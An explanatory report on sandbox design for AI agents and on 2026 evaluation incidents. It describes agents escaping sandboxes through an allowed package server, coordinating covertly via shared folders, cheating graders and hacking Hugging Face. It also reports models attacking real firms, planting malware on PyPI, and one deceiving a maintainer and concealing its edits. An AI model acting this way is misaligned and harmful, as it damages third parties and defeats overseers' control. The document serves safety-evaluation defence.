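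A container combines file-system limits with process isolation and gives the script its own file system. But it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can expose the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench to measure this risk. The benchmark places containers inside virtual machines and tests whether agents can escape the containers. When it was published in March 2026, agents succeeded against known misconfigurations but failed on the hardest scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

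A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks out of a container inside it still faces another boundary. This protects the host machine but not a live database on the network. If the virtual machine can connect to that database, a script with a valid password can still delete its tables.

Egress rules specify which outside addresses the sandbox can contact. Blocking the live database protects its tables, and blocking the mail server stops emails from going out. But if the task requires sending real emails, the rules have to allow the mail server, and then they can't separate emails to the right customer from emails to the wrong one. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic from the software that applies the rules.

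A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the passwords and tokens and attaches them to requests it approves. The script never has a password to copy, and the broker can approve merges while refusing requests to delete tables. It can't check whether a permitted merge is correct. It also has no control over a credential that someone left in a file, like the token the agent found at PocketOS, unless the egress rules force all traffic through the broker.

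### Choosing isolation with the Inspect toolkit

In AISI's Inspect toolkit, the tester chooses how to isolate the agent for each evaluation. AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the agent has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping to the host machine or compromising it. Network isolation controls the agent's contact with other systems, including the internet.

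Three plugins provide the environments. The Docker Compose plugin runs a set of containers on one machine and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

For the customer-records task, a tester might use Docker Compose to run one container for the agent's commands, another for the database and a third for an imitation mail server. The agent could have a full shell, which is loose tooling isolation, while the containers have no connection to outside networks. To see whether the agent would try to break out, the tester could move the same environment into a Proxmox virtual machine without changing the tools or network rules. Strong isolation on one axis doesn't make up for weak isolation on another. For example, a virtual machine with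 open internet access protects the host well but does little to protect outside organisations.

AISI lists security as one benefit of keeping Inspect outside the sandbox, because it says Inspect initiates and explicitly allows everything that happens inside. That is true of the commands the agent requests, but only loosely true of what those commands then do. Once Inspect starts tidy.py, the script deletes files and opens connections without any further request to Inspect, so the host and network restrictions have to handle those actions. Output also travels back from the sandbox to Inspect, and AISI acknowledges that sandboxed agents might one day try to attack Inspect's code.

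The toolkit reflects the dangers AISI expects, which at the time of release were mainly accidental damage to infrastructure. A well-configured container is often enough for that. AISI was also running more evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape its container, and these need a stronger layer of containment around it. None of the three axes covers credentials, so a tester who follows them still has to decide which passwords to put in the environment and what each one gives access to.

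### Replacing the effect with a recording stub

Isolation determines where an action can have effects, but the designer also has to decide what happens when the agent attempts one. A stub can record the call without performing it, the system can hold the change in a copy until someone accepts it, or the action can go ahead and a later action can compensate for it.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle risky skills from public marketplaces. These skills can include code as well as instructions. From 175,891 skills, the researchers selected 263 that contained a real danger and paired each with a harmless user request. The paper uses "sandbox" for a setup that includes separate folders for the project, the skill and the logs, along with invented credentials in a realistic format. Local stubs replace every API call, database operation, deployment command and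 request to a remote service. Each stub gives a fixed answer and records the details of the call.

As with the mock email tool in the customer-records task, the log shows what the agent tried to do. A judge model used the log to decide whether the agent had taken an unsafe action. Across 15 combinations of model and harness, the share of tasks with an unsafe action ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Liu and colleagues tested each task on an agent and revised the task if the danger didn't arise, so these rates describe tasks built around a risk.

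Unlike a mock tool with stored state, a stub with fixed answers doesn't reflect the agent's earlier actions. If the agent deletes the customer table and then searches for customers, the stub still returns them. An agent that checks its work may then waste time on the contradiction or conclude that it is in a test. The designer must also provide a stub for every service the agent might call, and the egress rules must block calls to any service the designer forgot.

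### Holding changes until someone commits them

An overlay is a layer of storage that holds changes. When tidy.py edits a file, the file system writes the new version to the overlay and leaves the original unchanged. If the script reads the file again, it gets the new version. Committing copies the contents of the overlay into the real file system, and aborting discards them.

In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) found overlays inconvenient for everyday use. They sketch a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, has a model write the code, and lets the user undo the result. An overlay hides changes from other programs until the user commits them, and the user can't undo them after that. Uncommitted layers also pile up, and the computer has to search through them each time it opens a file.

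NaSh uses an inverse overlay, which writes changes directly to the real files and saves the old versions in the overlay. Aborting restores the old versions. The user can keep working with the new files and undo the operation much later, as long as there is disk space for the old ones.

An ordinary overlay keeps a bad customer file away from the rest of the company until somebody commits it. With an inverse overlay, the nightly billing job may read the bad file and send invoices before anyone notices, and restoring the file won't recall the invoices. The inverse overlay suits a user who wants a better way to undo changes, but a tester who doesn't trust the agent needs an ordinary one.

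Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds changes until the user commits them. It also takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can see what each command changed and restore an earlier state. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and the user had to catch them before committing. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how often agents would catch their own mistakes, but YoloFS held the changes in every case.

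Holding back changes doesn't protect against actions that only read data. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, and discarding an overlay can't make a leaked password secret again. YoloFS therefore also controls which files the agent can read, and lets the user adjust those permissions as the work goes on.

The same mechanism lets an agent try several solutions in parallel. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes giving each attempt its own overlay and group of processes. The system accepts the first attempt to commit and invalidates the rest. An agent could use this method to compare three ways of merging the customer records without damaging the originals. But the first attempt to finish may be the least careful one, so any safety check has to come before the commit.

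### Transactions and their overhead

Databases have long protected data with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applied this to an agent's commands. The procedure is as follows:

1. Classify the command. Run it directly if it is on a list of safe commands, and refuse it if it is on a list of destructive ones.
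2. For any other command, copy the agent's working folder.
3. Run the command.
4. If the command reports an error, restore the copy. If it reports success, delete the copy.

Yan tested a prototype on a 250 MB Python project, using a model with only about 26 million parameters. The prototype blocked all 20 attempts to run listed destructive commands and restored the folder after all 20 induced failures. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

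The fourth step is a more serious weakness. The prototype restores the folder only when a command reports an error, but the worst commands in the customer-records task would report success. If the database were a file in the working folder, the agent could delete the customer table without an error, and the sandbox would immediately delete its copy of the old table. Yan's procedure protects the agent from half-finished installations and similar accidents. To protect against harmful commands that run without error, the sandbox would have to keep the copy until someone had checked the result.

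Yan measured the overhead by timing the installation of a Python package, which took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds in the sandbox. The paper reports the 1.82-second difference as a 14.5% overhead, but 1.82 is 39% of 4.69. Neither percentage is a good guide to the overhead for other commands, because most of the extra time is spent copying the 250 MB folder. The same delay would add 3% to a one-minute command and make a 0.1-second command take about 19 times as long.

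Copying only what has changed is much faster. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured agents that repair software by trying one path, then going back to try another. An average step changed 12.2% of the memory in use and about 0.005% of the file system. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, puts a new one on top, and restores running programs from a frozen copy. The table compares its speed with that of other methods. The last three rows are measurements from the same repair tasks, and the others are general ranges.

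| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Save and restart a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| E2B sandbox | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes | Yes |
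| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox saves state while the model is working out its next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait. State management took 39–51% of total running time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

The last two columns of the table matter as much as the speed. If a sandbox restores the files but not the running programs, a program may keep using data that no longer exists on disk. Dong and colleagues therefore save the files and programs at the same moment, and when restoring, they switch the files back before any program resumes.

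Quick restores make it easy for a safety tester to repeat a single decision. The tester can save the state just before the agent chooses between merging records and deleting the table, then run that choice a hundred times. This gives a good estimate of how often the agent makes each choice in that situation, but the tester still needs to test a variety of scenarios.

### Sagas

An email can't be held in an overlay if the rest of the task depends on the customer's reply. An action like this has to happen for real, and the only remedy afterwards is compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) described a compensation method for databases in *SAGAS*, which aimed to keep long transactions from making other users wait. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and let other work run in between. The system guarantees that either every short transaction finishes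 or compensating transactions make up for those that finished.

The algorithm works like this:

1. Divide the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which either takes effect completely or not at all.
2. For each step Tᵢ, define a compensating action Cᵢ.
3. Run the steps in order and record each one that finishes.
4. If every step finishes, stop.
5. If step Tⱼ fails, run Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁, starting with the compensation for the most recent step.

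Here is a saga for merging two customer records:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Archive records 4117 and 2203 | Delete the archived copies |
| T₂ | Merge 4117 into 2203 | Restore both records from the archive |
| T₃ | Email the customer about the merge | No inverse; send a correction |
| T₄ | Combine the two billing accounts | Separate the accounts |

Suppose the first three steps finish, but the billing system rejects T₄ because the accounts belong to two people. The saga runs C₃, which sends a correction, then C₂, which restores the two records, and then C₁, which deletes the archived copies. The database is back in its original state, but a customer has received two confusing emails. If the first one contained the other person's address, the correction doesn't undo the disclosure.

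Moving the email to the end mostly solves this problem. If the billing system rejects the request, nobody has written to the customer yet, and every finished step can be undone exactly. A designer should generally put the steps most likely to fail first and the irreversible one last. That isn't possible if a job has two irreversible steps, such as emails to two customers who both have to agree to a change.

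Reordering also doesn't stop other users from seeing and changing the merged record as soon as T₂ finishes. If a colleague adds an order to it before T₄ fails, restoring the originals from the archive will lose the order. The compensation has to account for later changes, which makes it harder to write than a simple restore. Compensations can also fail, and the saga then needs a retry or a person to complete them.

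### When nobody knows whether the action happened

The saga algorithm assumes that each step clearly succeeds or fails. But the connection might drop after the mail server accepts the message and before the confirmation arrives. A retry would then send the customer a second copy. If the saga instead treats the step as failed, it will undo the merge after emailing the customer about it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under this condition. The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each trial was run twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, for 2,880 pairs. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In those pairs, they completed the task correctly in only 46.7% of the runs with a lost confirmation.

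With a simple rule that retried after any error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as charging a customer twice. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, prevented every duplicate on the three workflows whose services supported it, but the duplicate rate across all 12 workflows was still 45.4%. These rates reflect the retry rule, which is part of the software around the model, and the services more than the models' judgement. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal work and recovery in further tests of commercial models.

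If a mock email tool reports every message as sent, the agent never has to deal with not knowing whether a message went out. A tester could create that situation by having the tool record the message and then return a timeout. The agent should check the outbox before it tries again, and the tester could see from the log whether it did.

### Compensation in agent systems

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted sagas to teams of language-model agents that plan and carry out a job together. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system cancels the related hotel and train reservations. It records which operations depend on which others, so it can work out what else has to change after a failure, even if a model has forgotten early steps in a long conversation. In the customer-records task, this record would show that undoing a merge also means moving back any orders assigned to the merged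 record.

Chang and Geng's examples include coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner and travel to a wedding. These involve many dependencies between people's plans, but they provide little evidence of whether a compensation would work on live software.

STRATUS is a group of agents that finds and repairs faults in cloud services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes how it saves a checkpoint for each repair and keeps a stack of the actions taken. A measure of the fault's severity then determines whether the repair stands or an undo agent reverses it. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that the system had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of test problems. That rate doesn't measure how much damage the undo agent prevented. The severity measure can also miss harm elsewhere. For example, a repair that restored a service but emailed every customer by mistake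 would probably count as an improvement.

Kang and colleagues see a weakness in both systems, which is that nobody can inspect the recovery path before the action. POLAR looks for one in advance. For each tool that changes something, a person records whether another tool reverses it and how reliably, and POLAR gives each recovery step u a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. The score of a whole recovery path π is that of its weakest step:

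φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

POLAR blocks the action if no complete path exists or the score is below 0.80. For a compensation that loses something, the score is w(1 − l), where w is the person's confidence in the entry and l is the share lost. With w = 0.95, POLAR allows a merge that the company can reverse with a 10% loss (a score of 0.855) but blocks one with a 20% loss (0.76). External side effects always score 0, so POLAR would block every email in the customer-records task, including the ones the company wants.

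POLAR can instead ask the user to confirm an action that has no recovery path, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the strict version, which had a mixed effect on task completion. They also warn that recovery may fail even when a recovery path exists in theory, and that the user may not have authorized an action even if it is reversible.

### What a rollback leaves behind

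Few agent systems can undo their external effects. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 had any rollback mechanism, the fewest for any operation tracked, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. Those 27 include works that only correct a stored fact or reverse part of a workflow. Ding and colleagues describe rollback of external effects, such as payments, as "rarer still" but don't count it separately. Their collection centres on agent memory and they don't claim it is complete, so it may miss recovery tools from other fields.

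A snapshot covers only the machine it was taken on. Yan acknowledges that restoring a file system can't "un-send" a request to another service. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the sandbox has to send the cloud provider a request to shut the server down. The sandbox would need a way to undo the agent's actions on every service the agent can use, and some services don't offer one.

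Restoring only part of a system can also break the rest. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a user who installs a software package and then another that depends on it. Undoing only the first installation removes something the second package needs. NaSh could give each file a version number and warn the user if a later operation changed the same file, but it would miss operations that only read the file unless it traced every read. The same problem arises in the customer database if an administrator restores last night's customer table but keeps today's orders, because some of those orders will belong to customers who aren't in the table.

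Each service that a sandbox allows extends the agent's reach through that service's own connections. Suppose the egress rules block the mail server but allow the company's support-ticket system, which emails the customer whenever someone closes a ticket. The agent can now send real emails by closing tickets, and no layer of the sandbox will detect them. To find such routes, the tester has to trace what each allowed service does with a request. A local copy of the ticket system would be safer, provided that nobody copied the live mail settings with it.

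## Evaluations in 2026 that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a service it allowed them to use and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In the same month, agents that AISI was testing with open internet access tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

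All three organisations were measuring how well models can attack computer systems, so they switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agent typically had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The table sorts the cases by how the agents reached the outside world.

| | Internet left open by mistake | Allowed service led outside | Internet open on purpose |
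|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Four Anthropic incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | AISI, July 2026 |
| What the agent was told | Get the flag; there is no internet access | Get the flag by exploiting a specified flaw | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network |
| What the environment allowed | Full internet access, unknown to the testers | A package server that many agents shared | Full internet access |
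| Boundary that failed | Network isolation, which was never in place | The package server, through unknown flaws | None; the testers relied on the agent's restraint |
| Harm | Break-ins, stolen credentials and data, malware on 15 systems | Break-in, stolen credentials, private code and data | Attempts to deceive real people; no lasting harm found |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, months later in the earliest cases | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI, within three days |

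In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari groups an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model with these cases. The article refers only generally to weak testing environments and access controls, which isn't enough to place the incident in any of the three columns.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI gave each agent its own container and blocked direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use its self-hosted instance of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Many agents shared one set of login credentials for it.

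OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to get to the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and added their own. By May 26 they had a working message board and had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

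On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use made the Artifactory server unavailable, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaw it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

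The agents also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages into folder names. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's egress rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production server processes, obtain more credentials and download four private code repositories. They also used an account and a rented container that belonged to customers of two other companies.

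The agents' motive was to cheat on the evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research group. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw was not exploitable. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks.

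However, the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that this was outside the scope of their tasks. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own research infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI found stored Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. This match helped the companies conclude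 on July 20 that they were probably investigating the same incident.

In the July 19 intrusion, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had given each run a fresh container, but the Artifactory server kept what earlier runs had stored. Testers who reset the sandbox also have to reset every shared service, or the next agent may be able to use what earlier agents left there.

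### Four incidents in one partner's environments

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. The evaluation company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic stated in each prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet.

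In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three, and later reported that the model also deleted records.

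Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude used to enter the company's database. An internal research model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

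In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the runs in all four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents while they were happening. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in the July account, and neither had detected the activity.

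### A false statement and a missing list

Anthropic had told the agents in these incidents that they had no internet access, but their connections to the internet worked. An agent in this position can conclude either that the statement is wrong or that the internet it has reached is part of the simulation. The second conclusion isn't absurd, because test networks often contain realistic copies of outside services.

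The same thing could happen in the customer-records task. If the tester tells the agent that the mail server is a mock, the agent has little reason to hesitate before sending a trial message to every customer. If the server is live, the tester's false statement has removed a reason for caution.

If a prompt falsely says that a server is simulated, this explains an agent's early mistakes better than its later ones. Suppose the agent trusts the prompt enough to put the odds at 99 to 1 that the server is simulated. It then sees a sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to about 10 to 1. A second such sign makes them about even, and a third makes them about 10 to 1 that the server is real. This assumes the signs are independent, but a careful imitation would produce several at once. Even so, Mythos 5 had many chances to reconsider, because it reached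 the internet at about action 30 and continued to action 1,881.

Anthropic found only three points in the run where Mythos 5 clearly interpreted what it observed as evidence that the internet was real. At one of these points, early in the run, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

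The prompts also didn't list the systems in scope. Without a list, an agent looking for the flag has to guess which machines it is authorized to attack, and Opus 4.7 guessed from what it could reach. It correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name matched and the exercise's network led to it. A truthful statement about the internet might not have stopped this attack, but a list of permitted targets would have ruled it out explicitly.

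Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. The instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open, which would make the claim false. This improvement takes little effort, but replays of the transcripts suggest that a reminder of the scope becomes less effective within a few turns.

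### Open internet access at AISI

AISI ran one challenge 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary.

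In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. The most serious case began when Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge as intended. It saw one of the simulated machines connecting regularly to GitHub, where developers share code, and wrongly assumed that an outside project there belonged to its target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

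The agent submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people files and messages directly, and one recipient who suspected an attack opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

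One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. GitHub connected runs that were supposed to be separate, as Artifactory had at OpenAI. That connection makes the count of 10 runs harder to interpret, because an agent that finds another's accounts may be more likely to overstep.

AISI noticed the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems, and AISI would probably have taken longer to notice if the agent had used only ordinary web traffic.

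### Were they all misconfigurations?

Misconfiguration explains only some of these cases. If the testers had set up every system exactly as they intended, the four Anthropic incidents wouldn't have happened, because the agents would have had no internet access. OpenAI's agents could still have escaped, because OpenAI meant them to use the package server and nobody knew about its flaws. AISI's agents would have had the same open internet access.

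OpenAI and AISI made avoidable choices. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials and let the evaluation continue after the June alert. AISI writes that it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. These decisions turned out badly, but a check that the system matched its specification would have found nothing wrong.

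AISI's case did include a configuration error, but it was in the task, not the network. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent left its scope. Other agents left their scope even though they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't explain every case.

A more useful common factor is that many of the agents couldn't finish their tasks as intended. Two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets, and OpenAI had unintentionally given agents impossible exercises. An agent that runs out of legitimate options has more reason to try illegitimate ones. Testers can reduce this risk by solving each task themselves beforehand. They can also give the agent a way to stop and report a problem, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

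### Searching for incidents after the fact

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. It had looked through 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents.

Incidents this rare are very hard to find by sampling. A random 1% sample of the runs, or about 1,400 transcripts, would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required about 55,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

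Even the full search missed the January incident, because the AI agent Anthropic used to look for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs, and the incident among them, in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

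Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but doesn't rule out further cases. A search with an independent 47% chance of detecting each serious incident would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. The four cases are also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

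A model's own reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent's repeated claims that its environment was simulated led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The large search did find that incident again, but it might have missed one with equally persuasive reasoning and fewer visible consequences.

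METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations. It reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. Both were running again by August 31. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused on that date, awaiting review or an updated monitor.

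A new classifier monitors the internal evaluations as they run. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behavior in the known incidents. This is a necessary test, but future incidents may involve different behavior.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

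- Run the evaluation in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it leaves the scope.

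Verified isolation would have prevented all four Anthropic incidents, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server. A supervised escape attempt has a better chance of finding such flaws. However, OpenAI's agents succeeded by combining discoveries from many runs, and a short trial with one agent may not reproduce that. When an evaluation needs the internet, as AISI believed its own did, it can't be isolated, and evaluators have to rely mainly on live monitoring.

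OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and put every agent there in a small virtual machine, at first with all outbound connections blocked. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. Each type of work needs a separate review before it can resume. OpenAI also plans to monitor its models' reasoning more broadly and centralise its incident response. The change to incident response may matter as much as any technical barrier, because responders to the June 27 alert had seen the agents exchanging messages and the evaluation had continued.

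In August, AISI announced more detailed network controls, monitoring during each run and checks that its tasks are solvable. It also decided to require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. On October 23, AISI (2026) reported that it had since done extensive work on evaluation security, sandboxing and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* describes a stricter policy in which AISI will run future evaluations without internet access. That would make the evaluations safer but remove some of the realism AISI had wanted.

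### METR's investigations

For the OpenAI investigation, two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

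The investigation's scope excluded some of the most important questions about OpenAI's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. METR gives the official starting date as June 26, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. METR didn't assess the training runs in May, OpenAI's investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies, so the account of the missed warnings rests on OpenAI's own report.

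OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

By September 9, METR had agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which would end in early November if counted from September 9, and can be extended. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents by late October. AISI also intended to have METR review its incident, and in August the two were still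 working out the scope.

In October, Anthropic gave METR a more permanent role. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR researchers will have the same level of access to internal systems as employees. Six METR employees will take part, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in predefined categories, such as user data and details of how the models are built. Investigators with standing access could examine an incident as it happens, which METR couldn't do at OpenAI.

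### Operational failure or model misbehavior

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Claude had been told it had no internet access and asked to break into a target. It hadn't deliberately tried to escape, and the newest of the three models stopped on its own once it identified its target as real.

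Anthropic revised this account in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models pursued the task recklessly. It regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The encouraging case also looks weaker, because the newest model continued its attack in most replays. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

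The revised account fits the evidence better. The false statement about the internet doesn't excuse Opus 4.7's attack, because the model had identified its target as a real company. Mythos 5 had a better excuse, but it never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though it had recognised that the upload would be unacceptable if it was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares this behaviour to that of OpenAI's agents, which also pursued a goal after their reasoning had identified a problem.

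AISI's runs allow a rough comparison of models with the same internet access. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. If open access alone had caused the behavior, the rates should have been more similar. The faulty prompts and the accounts reused between runs make the exact difference unreliable, but it is large enough to suggest that the model mattered.

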